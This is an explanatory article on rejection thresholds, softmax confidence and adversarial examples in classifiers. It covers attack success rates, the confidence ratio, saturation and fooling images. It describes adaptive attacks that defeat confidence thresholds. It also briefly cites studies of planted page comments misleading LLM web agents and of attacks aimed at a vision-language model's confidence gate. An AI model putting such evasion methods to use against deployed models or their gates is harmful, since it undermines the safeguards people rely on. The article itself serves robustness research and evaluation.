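# Rejection thresholds, attack success and classifier confidence as a sign of robustness

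## Rejection thresholds, confidence and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. It normally answers every time, but a classifier with a reject option can also decline to answer, and the case then goes to a person or a safer default. Engineers have studied this idea since the 1950s. Such a classifier usually relies on the confidence score it already produces for each answer, and declines when the score is below a cut-off called the rejection threshold.

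Researchers later tried using rejection thresholds to defend against manipulation. A small, deliberate change to an input can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. A threshold stops the wrong answers that come with low confidence, but others get past even a strict threshold, and their confidence scores can be almost as high as those of correct answers.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier gives one number per class, the logit, which may be large or small, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into numbers that behave like probabilities:

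$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits for one photograph are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that sum gives softmax outputs of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. The classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.844. Theoretical work on rejection, such as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), also starts by normalising the exponentials and picking the largest result. Three of the defences in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) use the largest softmax output directly as the score for accepting an input.

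The formula does not guarantee that answers given with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. A network whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way is called calibrated.

### Adversarial examples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, give the standard definition. If a classifier gets an input $x$ right but gives a different answer after a small change $\delta$ is added, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. A norm measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. A robustness figure applies only to one norm and one budget. The $L_\infty$ norm limits how far any single pixel value may move. For colour photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, Stutz and his co-authors allowed 0.03, which is about eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The $L_0$ norm limits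 how many values may change, but not by how much.

An attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute which way to nudge each pixel to increase the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent, the most common attack, is a heuristic that repeats this nudge many times and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) point out in *ATRO* that finding adversarial examples for neural networks is NP-hard in general. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded.

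Attacks often fail, though, against classifiers that have had adversarial training, in which they learn from adversarial examples generated during training. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) reports that such classifiers still get more than half of attacked inputs right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacked input counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong. The paper concludes that a classifier should refuse the inputs it would get wrong, whether or not someone has tampered with them.

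### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out when a classifier should refuse to answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a refusal $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1-p$, so the classifier should refuse when $p$ is below $1-c$. At exactly $1-c$, the two choices are equally good. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, work through the case $c = 0.2$, where the cut-off is 0.8. The classifier would then answer for the cat at 0.844, but it would refuse if $c$ were 0.1, because the cut-off would be 0.9. When refusing carries no penalty, the classifier may as well refuse everything. With two classes and $c$ at one half or more, it never has a reason to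 refuse, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half.

As the cut-off $t$ rises, the classifier accepts fewer errors, but its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, falls. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, gave integrals for the refusal rate and the rate of accepted errors, which show how many errors each extra refusal avoids. Inputs that drop out when $t$ moves from 0.80 to 0.81 each had roughly a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so a hundred extra refusals avoid about twenty errors and discard about eighty correct answers. Near 0.95, a hundred extra refusals avoid only about five errors. Adding up the avoided errors over the full range of cut-offs gives the error rate from the refusals alone, without any labelled examples. The refusal rate also has an upper limit. A classifier that errs on 5% of inputs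 when it must always answer can refuse at most a quarter of inputs at a cut-off of 0.8, since every refused input has at least a 20% chance of error.

All of this assumes that $p$ is the true probability. Charoenphakdee and his co-authors warn that estimates of it can be unreliable when the model is highly flexible, as deep networks are. An attacker looks for inputs where the estimate is badly wrong. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) states that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the accepted answers if and only if, for any two thresholds $a < b$, the classifier is right no more often on inputs with confidence between $a$ and $b$ than on inputs with confidence above $b$. Doku was considering recommender systems and clinical triage, without an adversary. An attacker who can push enough wrong answers to the top of the confidence scale breaks this condition, and then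 raising the threshold can make the accepted answers less accurate.

Confidence may also be the wrong signal for detecting adversarial examples. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot tell the classes apart in some region, from novelty, where an input is unlike anything in the training data. They list adversarial examples under novelty. They argue that models which learn only the relation from inputs to classes, including standard neural networks, can support rejection for ambiguity but not for novelty. On that view, a confidence threshold would catch an adversarial example only when the input also looked ambiguous.

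### Which direction is stricter

Lowering the threshold makes a rejection rule looser if the threshold is on confidence, but stricter if it is on a suspicion score, which is any number that rises as an input looks less trustworthy.

The simplest suspicion score is one minus confidence. Write $m$ for confidence. Subtracting both sides from one reverses the inequality:

$$m \ge 0.85 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1 - m \le 0.15$$

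So accepting inputs with a confidence of at least 0.85 is the same as accepting inputs with a suspicion of at most 0.15. The cat photograph, with confidence 0.844 and suspicion 0.156, narrowly fails both tests. Raising the confidence cut-off to 0.90 is the same as lowering the suspicion cut-off to 0.10.

Published work uses both conventions. Hellman and Raviv raise $t$ to refuse more, while *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's trade-off with a threshold $\lambda$ that is lowered to refuse more. *SafetyNet* (2017), a system for detecting adversarial images, divides the second-highest class confidence by the highest and refuses when the result is above a threshold. For the cat photograph, the result is 0.114 / 0.844, or about 0.135. The paper calls this number a classification confidence, but it rises as the classifier becomes less sure, so it is a suspicion score.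 It is unrelated to the confidence ratio defined below.

### What the measures count

In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images. The threshold rejects 9 of those 900 and 40 of the 100 misclassified images. An attacker then alters the 900 correctly classified images, and 350 of them are both misclassified and accepted.

The false rejection rate is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the threshold rejects, here 9 in 900, or 1%. It does not measure the effect of attacks or count the 40 errors that the threshold stopped.

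Coverage is 951 in 1,000, or 95.1%. It doesn't distinguish the 40 useful refusals from the 9 harmful ones, so it should be reported with accuracy. Accuracy on the accepted images is 891 in 951, about 94%, compared with 90% with no refusals. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the common practice of plotting accuracy against the refusal rate over the whole range, because a classifier that nearly always answers but is often wrong is no use in practice, and neither is one that is nearly always right but seldom answers.

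The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that are both accepted and wrongly classified, here 350 in 900, or about 39%. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar measure, the share of points at which an attacker can force a wrong prediction, with and without a rejection rule. A classifier that rejects every input has an attack success rate of zero, so the figure means little without coverage or the false rejection rate. It also leaves out the harm of wrongful rejection. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* includes an attack that lowers confidence until the classifier rejects a good input, which counts as a failed attack by this measure.

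The confidence ratio is the mean confidence on accepted, correctly classified clean inputs divided by the mean confidence in the wrong class on accepted adversarial examples. If those means are 0.97 and 0.92, the ratio is about 1.05. With the same means, it would be 1.05 whether 3 or 350 adversarial examples passed, and it is undefined if none pass. Both means cover only inputs that the threshold accepts, so changing the threshold can change the ratio even if the classifier and the attack stay the same. The ratio also measures differences in confidence that the rejection rule ignores. This follows from a remark by Charoenphakdee and colleagues about Chow's rule. With a cut-off of 0.8, the rule accepts an input whether its top probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

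AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 for guessing. It averages over every possible threshold, including those that nobody would use. Stutz and colleagues left it out of their main results because a system that rejects a large share of the clean inputs it classifies correctly is unacceptable, however well it does on attacks. One of their side experiments supports this choice. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they compared versions of one training method that differed in a single setting. The version with an AUROC of 0.74 had an error of 43.0% under attack at the threshold they cared about, while a version with a lower AUROC, 0.64, had an error of 32.8%.

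### Fixing the threshold before the attack

An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the attack will tend to choose one that separates that attack from clean data, so the result may hold only for that attack. A real attacker arrives after the defender has fixed the threshold, and can adapt to it.

Stutz and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 clean test images and chose the confidence cut-off so that at least 99% of those the classifier got right would pass. They call this a 99% true positive rate, which is a false rejection rate of at most 1%. Only then did they measure attacks, on a different 1,000 images. The cut-off depends on only the ten or so correctly classified images with the lowest confidence, so a different sample could shift it somewhat. Still, fixing the false rejection rate is much fairer than using the same cut-off for every classifier. The procedure gave a cut-off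 of about 0.6 for one of their classifiers on SVHN, but 0.6 might reject a very different share of clean images on another classifier.

With the threshold $\tau$ in place, they compute a thresholded robust error. Take every test input for which at least one version within the budget, the unaltered one included, passes the threshold. The robust error is the share of these for which some version passes and is also misclassified:

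$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{n : \text{some } x'\in A_n \text{ has } f(x')\neq y_n\}}{\#\{n : A_n \text{ is not empty}\}}$$

Here $A_n$ is the set of all versions $x'$ of the test input $x_n$ within the budget that have confidence of at least $\tau$, # denotes the number of inputs, $f$ is the predicted class and $y_n$ is the true one. At $\tau = 0$ the classifier accepts everything and the formula reduces to the ordinary robust error. Searching all of $A_n$ is infeasible for a neural network, so Stutz and colleagues ran several attacks with many restarts and kept, for each image, the adversarial example with the highest confidence. They counted an image as an error if the classifier accepted and misclassified either the clean version or that adversarial example.

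In the invented test, suppose the attacker gets none of the 49 refused images past the threshold. The numerator is then the 350 successful attacks plus the 60 clean images that the classifier accepted but got wrong, and the denominator is 951. The robust error is about 43%, a little above the attack success rate, because ordinary mistakes count too. This measure also misses forced refusals, since it counts no error when the clean image is accepted and classified correctly and every altered version is either refused or classified correctly.

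Two questions remain to be answered with evidence. The first is whether the confidence ratio falls as rejection becomes stricter, and for which classifiers and attacks. The second is whether a high ratio, or high confidence alone, shows that a classifier is robust.

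## Why stricter rejection can shrink the confidence ratio

The confidence ratio counts only accepted inputs, so adding a rejection threshold to a trained classifier can change the ratio without changing any input's class or confidence. Rejecting the least confident inputs raises the average confidence of those that remain, just as a basketball squad's average height rises if the club drops everyone under 1.90 metres.

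### Limits on the ratio

Suppose the classifier accepts an input only if its confidence is at least $\tau$. Write $m_c$ for the ratio's mean over correct inputs and $m_a$ for its mean over adversarial examples. Both means lie between $\tau$ and 1. The ratio $R = m_c/m_a$ is therefore largest when $m_c = 1$ and $m_a = \tau$, and smallest when these values are the other way round:

$$\tau \le R \le \frac{1}{\tau}$$

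The ratio can be at most 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and at most 1.11 at 0.9. At 0.99 it must be between 0.99 and 1.01. These limits apply to any classifier and any attack, as long as at least one input of each kind passes the threshold.

A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, a ratio of 1.05 is about the highest possible. At a threshold of 0.5, the same ratio means that the two groups have nearly equal average confidence, even though one average could have been twice the other.

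Even with no threshold, the confidence ratio cannot exceed $K$, the number of classes, because the largest of $K$ softmax outputs is never below $1/K$. The limit is 10 with ten classes and 2 with two.

The limits force the ratio towards 1 as the threshold approaches 1, but the ratio can still rise between lower thresholds. For example, it could rise from 1.02 at a threshold of 0.5 to 1.08 at 0.85 and stay within the limits.

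### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. A classifier with ten classes gets ten clean images right, with these confidences:

0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00

An attacker alters all ten images, and the classifier gets every altered version wrong. Its confidences in the wrong classes are:

0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95

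| Threshold | Mean of accepted correct inputs | Mean of accepted fooled inputs | Confidence ratio | Attack success | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.620 | 1.47 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.714 | 1.28 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.968 | 0.925 | 1.05 | 20% | 20% |

A threshold of 0.5 removes the three least confident fooled inputs and no correct ones, so the confidence ratio's fall from 1.47 to 1.28 comes entirely from the rise in the fooled group's mean. Between 0.5 and 0.85 both means rise, the fooled group's by about 30% and the correct group's by only 6%. The correct group's mean started at 0.914, so it could gain at most about 9% before reaching 1, while the fooled group's starting mean of 0.62 could gain 61%.

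Raising the threshold to 0.60 halves attack success and lowers the ratio to 1.16 without rejecting any correct inputs. Raising it further to 0.85 stops three more attacks but also rejects two correct inputs. At 0.96, half the correct inputs are rejected and no fooled inputs pass, so the ratio is undefined.

At the 0.85 threshold, confidence is only a little less reliable for ranking correct inputs above fooled ones than it is without a threshold, even though the ratio is just 1.05. In a random pair of accepted inputs, one correct and one fooled, the correct one has the higher confidence about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Without a threshold, it does about 91% of the time.

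The ratio makes the loss look bigger because confidences near 1 differ little in proportion. If we instead compare suspicion, defined as one minus confidence, the fooled inputs that pass at 0.85 average 0.075 and the correct ones 0.0325. That is still a factor of 2.3, compared with 4.4 when there is no threshold.

### The condition for a fall

With many inputs, one can treat the confidences in each group as a smooth distribution. Let $h$ be the density of a group at $\tau$ divided by the share of the group that the classifier still accepts. If the threshold rises by a tiny amount $d\tau$, the classifier refuses a fraction $h\,d\tau$ of the inputs it was accepting. Each of these has confidence $\tau$, which is $m - \tau$ below the group's accepted mean $m$. Losing them raises the mean at the rate

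$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = h\,(m-\tau)$$

Reliability engineers use the same formula for machines. There, $\tau$ is a machine's age, $h$ is the hazard rate (the rate at which machines still working at that age break down), and $m-\tau$ is the average life a surviving machine has left. Gupta and Bradley (2008) show in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* that this average remaining life changes with age at the rate $h(m-\tau) - 1$. Adding 1, the rate at which $\tau$ itself increases, gives the rate of change of $m$, which is the formula above.

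The equivalent rule for a list of $n$ numbers with mean $m$ is that dropping the lowest value $x$ raises the mean by $(m-x)/(n-1)$. In the worked example, rejecting the fooled input with confidence 0.35 raises the mean confidence on fooled inputs by $0.27/9 = 0.03$, from 0.62 to 0.65.

The ratio falls when the fooled group's mean rises faster in proportion to its own size. Dividing each rate by its mean gives the condition

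$$h_a\left(1-\frac{\tau}{m_a}\right) > h_c\left(1-\frac{\tau}{m_c}\right)$$

When fooled inputs are less confident on average ($m_a < m_c$), the bracket on the right is the larger one, which works against a fall in the ratio. The ratio then falls only if the fooled inputs are sufficiently more concentrated just above the threshold than the correct ones, so that raising the threshold rejects them at a higher rate. This holds in the worked example, at least at the lower thresholds, because most correct inputs have confidence near the top of the range.

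A smooth example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the fooled inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a simplification, and the correct ones follow the density $9x^8$, which rises steeply towards 1 and has a mean of 0.9. Both belong to the beta family, a flexible set of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. For this family, Gupta and Bradley give the accepted mean directly:

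$$m(\tau) = \frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{a+b}\,h(\tau)$$

The fooled group's even spread has $a = b = 1$, and the correct group's steep curve has $a = 9$ and $b = 1$. At a threshold of 0.5, $h$ is 2 for the fooled group and about 0.035 for the correct group, so raising the threshold by 0.01 refuses about 2% of the accepted fooled inputs and 0.035% of the accepted correct ones. This raises the fooled mean from 0.75 to about 0.755, or about 0.7%, and the correct mean by less than 0.02%. The ratio drops from 1.8 with no threshold to 1.20 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.02 at 0.85.

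How quickly the accepted mean $m$ rises with the threshold $\tau$ depends on the shape of the confidence distribution. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004) prove in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* that $m$ rises more slowly than $\tau$, so that $m - \tau$ shrinks, whenever the density is log-concave. This means that the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere, as it does for a bell curve. The same result holds for any density that keeps increasing up to the maximum confidence, which is a plausible shape for a classifier that is very sure of most of its answers.

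The ratio can fall sharply when the confidence of fooled inputs has two separate peaks. If half the fooled inputs have confidence 0.50 and half have 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 rejects the first half. This halves attack success but raises the mean confidence of the accepted fooled inputs from 0.745 to 0.99. With the correct inputs from the worked example, the ratio falls from 1.23 to 0.92, so the remaining fooled inputs have a higher mean confidence than the correct ones.

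### Fewer accepted errors, but sometimes a larger share

For a fixed set of attacked inputs, a stricter confidence threshold cannot increase attack success, because every input it accepts would also pass a looser one. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, tested this on small photographs and handwritten digits. They made adversarial examples against one network, then ran them through other classifiers at a range of confidence thresholds. As the threshold rose, the share of attacked inputs that were accepted and misclassified fell steadily for a plain network and for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

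The share of *accepted answers* that are wrong can still go up, as Doku's condition allows. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose an action on a web page and return a probability for it, while an attacker plants a false comment on the page. In one of these tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 cut the accepted wrong answers from 696 to 464, but their share of all accepted answers rose from 75.32% to 95.87%. These figures imply that the accepted right answers fell from 228 to 20, a drop of over 90%, while the accepted wrong answers fell by a third.

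This can also happen without an attacker. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain it using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at 0 for an even guess between two classes and has no upper limit. A threshold rejects the answers with margins nearest zero, both right and wrong. They prove that, if the margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, as bell curves do, raising the threshold increases accuracy among the accepted answers when the classifier is right at least half the time without a threshold, and reduces it when the classifier is right less often than that.

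If margins follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, 31% of answers are right without a threshold. With a threshold of 1, about 7% of all inputs get right answers that pass and 31% get wrong answers that pass, so only 18% of accepted answers are right. Accepted errors still fall by more than half, from 69% of all inputs to 31%.

Jones and colleagues saw this pattern in a classifier of hair colour in photographs of celebrities. As the threshold rose, accuracy among accepted answers improved overall but fell for the group on which the classifier made the most mistakes. A classifier under attack is in a similar position, because a successful attack can easily push accuracy on the attacked inputs below one half.

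The confidence ratio cannot show any of this, since it ignores how many inputs pass.

### When stricter rejection raises the ratio

If the classifier is more confident on the fooled inputs than on the correct ones, the ratio starts below 1 and rises as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose all ten fooled inputs in the worked example had confidence 0.99. The ratio would be 0.92 with no threshold and 0.98 at a threshold of 0.85, because refusing the two least confident correct inputs raises the correct mean while the fooled mean stays at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.985 the ratio would exceed 1, but the classifier would refuse 70% of the correct inputs and still accept every fooled one.

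This case is plausible. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* observes that classifiers with ordinary training tend to give high confidence to both clean and adversarial inputs, and uses 0.95 for both as an example. The ratio then starts at 1.

The ratio can also rise when it starts above 1. If all ten inputs that fooled the classifier had confidence 0.90, the ratio would rise from 1.02 with no threshold to 1.08 with a threshold of 0.85. The stricter threshold would reject two correct answers and stop no attacks.

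A rejection rule that uses something other than confidence can also raise the ratio. Suppose a separate detector checks each input for tampering and removes the five most confident fooled inputs in the original example, but no clean ones. The remaining fooled inputs have a mean confidence of 0.45, and the ratio rises from 1.47 to 2.03. The limits $\tau$ and $1/\tau$ do not apply because the detector rejects inputs based on its own suspicion score, so an input can pass with any confidence.

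On these numbers, the confidence threshold of 0.60 and the detector both halve attack success and refuse no correct inputs, but the confidence ratio is 1.16 with the threshold and 2.03 with the detector. The threshold removed the five least confident fooled inputs and the detector removed the five most confident, so together they would stop all ten.

A real detector can catch adversarial examples more easily when the classifier is confident in the wrong answer, as the one in *SafetyNet* does. Outside adversarial attacks, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) describes a second check for inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned but closely resemble one of them. Of the inputs of this kind that a softmax threshold had accepted with high confidence, the check rejected 375 out of 388 in a collection of aircraft photographs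 and 189 out of 281 in a collection of birds. This shows that a second signal can remove high-confidence inputs, which a confidence threshold rejects last. It does not show that the check would withstand an attacker, because nobody had manipulated these images.

### Retraining and renewed attacks

So far we have changed only the selection and kept the confidences fixed. In published comparisons, two other things often change too.

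Retraining the classifier can change the confidence or the class it gives the same image. Stutz and colleagues, for example, train a classifier to be less confident on attacked inputs. In the worked example, suppose retraining lowers the confidence of every fooled input by 0.15 and leaves the correct inputs unchanged. At a threshold of 0.60, attack success then drops from 50% to 30% and the ratio rises from 1.16 to 1.25. The stronger defence has the higher ratio here, whereas raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 on the original classifier lowers both attack success and the ratio.

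A defence can change a classifier's confidence without training on adversarial examples. Abbasi and Gagné combined the answers of a group of networks, most of which specialise in a subset of the classes. On handwritten digits, this gave much lower confidence on most misclassified adversarial examples and left confidence on clean images roughly unchanged. On the photographs, it also lowered confidence on some clean images.

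When the evaluator fixes the false rejection rate, retraining a classifier can also move its threshold. Part of any difference between the confidence ratios of two classifiers then comes from which inputs each threshold accepts. An evaluator can compare the classifiers first without a threshold, to see how much the confidences have changed, and then at the same false rejection rate, to see how each classifier performs in use.

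When an attack ignores the threshold, a stricter threshold can only remove some of the altered images it produces. But an attacker who knows the new threshold can search again with a different aim. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* includes attacks designed to produce confident wrong answers, and Stutz and colleagues test their own method with an attack that maximises confidence.

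A renewed attack can raise or lower the ratio. In the worked example, at a threshold of 0.85, attack success is 20% and the ratio is 1.05. If the attacker pushes two of the refused images just over the threshold, to 0.86 and 0.88, attack success doubles to 40% and the ratio rises to 1.08, because the classifier is less confident on these two than on the two fooled images that had already passed. If the attacker could push all ten images to 0.99, attack success would rise to 100% and the ratio would fall to 0.98.

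An evaluator can separate these effects by first changing only the threshold on a fixed set of attacked images, then repeating the attack at each threshold. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) makes a related separation for models that answer questions about images. It uses a gate, a rule that decides whether to accept an answer based on the model's internal activations. With the gate's threshold fixed, it reports attacks carried over from another target separately from attacks aimed at the gate. The paper also tried three thresholds, which accepted between 10% and 53% of the wrong answers on clean images. Accuracy among accepted answers dropped under attack at all three, and in seven or eight of the twelve test settings that accuracy was lower than if the model had accepted every answer.

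In the worked example, raising the threshold to 0.85 while the attack stayed the same lowered the ratio from 1.47 to 1.05 and attack success from 100% to 20%. When the attacker then pushed every image to 0.99 confidence, the ratio fell again, to 0.98, but attack success returned to 100%. A falling ratio alone is therefore not evidence that robustness has increased or decreased. Distinguishing the two cases requires the attack success rate and the false rejection rate at the same threshold, measured with an attack that has been able to adapt to that threshold.

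## What softmax confidence measures, and what theory says about detection

A confidence threshold stops an attacker only to the extent that wrong answers come with lower confidence than right ones. The softmax formula doesn't ensure this, and a classifier can give a confidence near 1 to a wrong answer or to an image that shows nothing.

### A comparison between classes

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax outputs, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor and the factor cancels. The cat photograph had logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a confidence of 0.844. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 also give 0.844, and so do −6, −8 and −9. If class 1 has the highest logit, its confidence is

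$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne 1} e^{-(z_1-z_j)}}$$

which depends only on the winning logit's lead over each of the others. A classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and fox must divide its confidence among those three, even for a photograph of a toaster. If some detail of the toaster raises the cat logit well above the other two, the confidence is high. The formula has no term for how closely the image resembles the training photographs.

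As the lead grows, confidence soon runs out of room to reflect it:

| Logits | Lead over second class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.844 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 4 | 0.980 |
| 20, 10, 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, a softmax confidence very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. With three classes, this happens once the winning logit leads both others by about 18. Any larger lead gives the same confidence, an effect known as saturation.

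Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) show in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that saturation can hide very large differences between logits. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified a photograph of an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99. They then made three altered versions that the network classified as a radio, each with a confidence of 1, although their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. On the same network, no photograph in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, produced a logit above about 52, and the maximum for the radio class was about 23. The logits of all three altered images are therefore clearly abnormal, but their confidence is no different from that of an easy photograph.

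The same paper describes an attack that makes a strong adversarial example look weak. It raises the logits of two wrong classes while keeping them close to each other. If those logits are 200.4 and 200 and all the others are much lower, the confidence is only 0.60. In the experiments, confidence stayed near 0.6 while the images became steadily better at fooling a second network that the attack had not used. A strict confidence threshold would reject such images, but their low confidence makes them look like ordinary ambiguous photographs.

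*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) proposed rejecting any input whose top logit is far above the usual range for the predicted class. The limit is the upper quartile of logits from genuine images plus a multiple of the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half). With a multiple of 4, the check flagged no genuine image on ResNet-50. But it catches only attackers who keep raising the logit after the input is already misclassified. With a thousand classes, a top logit 12 above every other gives a confidence above 0.99, so an attacker can stop there and stay within the range of logits that genuine photographs produce.

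### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that saturation is unavoidable for a large family of networks once inputs are extreme enough. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their other layers are linear or pool values by taking an average or a maximum.

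Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the steepest slope leads class $j$ by

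$$\alpha\,(s_k - s_j) + (a_k - a_j)$$

which grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose the slopes for three classes are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 and the constants are 0, 1 and 2. At $\alpha = 10$ the logits are 3, 3 and 1 and the confidence is 0.47. It reaches 0.98 at $\alpha = 50$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 100$.

The argument works only if one slope is steeper than all the others. The theorem therefore assumes that no two classes have identical coefficients in any region, and it excludes the negligible set of directions in which two slopes tie. Hein and his co-authors consider the assumption very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever break it. The theorem also applies only if inputs can grow without limit.

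Temperature scaling, a common method of improving calibration, divides every logit by a constant. In the example, dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at smaller values of $\alpha$, but it is back above 0.9999 at $\alpha = 1{,}000$. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option would detect these inputs. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples. Far from all the training examples, those logits become equal and the confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes. In ReLU networks, the logits keep changing linearly far from the data, and softmax turns the growing gaps between them into near-certainty.

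Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To see whether the effect survives, Hein and his co-authors scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. For ordinary networks trained on four different datasets, at least 98.7% of the noise images still had confidence above 95%.

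### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found meaningless images that neural networks classified with high confidence. Their program mutated images at random and kept those that received the highest confidence for each class. For a network that reads handwritten digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds, though none of the images looked like a digit. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11%. Images mutated pixel by pixel, which look like television static, reached a median of only 21.59%, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the program found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

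These fooling images have no clean original and no correct class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense and the attack success rate does not count them. They still matter for a rejection threshold, which should also reject meaningless input.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a standard classifier learns the probability of each class given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. The classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region gets high confidence even if it looks nothing like a starfish. This supports Hendrickx and colleagues' view that such models cannot reject novel inputs.

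Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on newer classifiers and added a much simpler attack. It starts with a black image, picks a pixel and a colour channel at random, and tries a random value. If confidence in the target class rises, it keeps the change. It needs no access to the network's parameters, only the confidence it returns. After 50,000 tries for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, the results were:

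| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Median share of pixels changed | Classes fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% | 89.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% | 96.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% | 100% |

For AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mean is well below the median because the attack did poorly on a minority of classes. ViT-B/16, a transformer and the most recent of the three designs, had no such group of classes. More than half of its thousand nearly black images would pass a confidence threshold of 0.99.

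The rerun also shows that AlexNet's low confidence on static in 2014 came from a short search. With the original budget of about 8,000 tries per class, Gupta and colleagues got a similar median confidence, 25.89%. With 50,000 tries, the median rose to 99.91%.

Retraining on fooling images as an extra class has had mixed results. In 2014, it cut the median confidence for patterned images on AlexNet from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not help the digit network. In 2025, SPOOF reached median confidences of at least 97% on all three retrained classifiers with a budget of 150,000 tries. But Gupta and his co-authors retrained only the last layer, so their result is weak evidence about more thorough retraining.

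### Calibration and robustness

Calibration is an average over a specified set of inputs, usually clean test images. Robustness depends on the worst version of each image within the attacker's budget, and a clean test set contains none of those versions. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on clean images and still misclassify some altered version of every one of them with 0.99 confidence.

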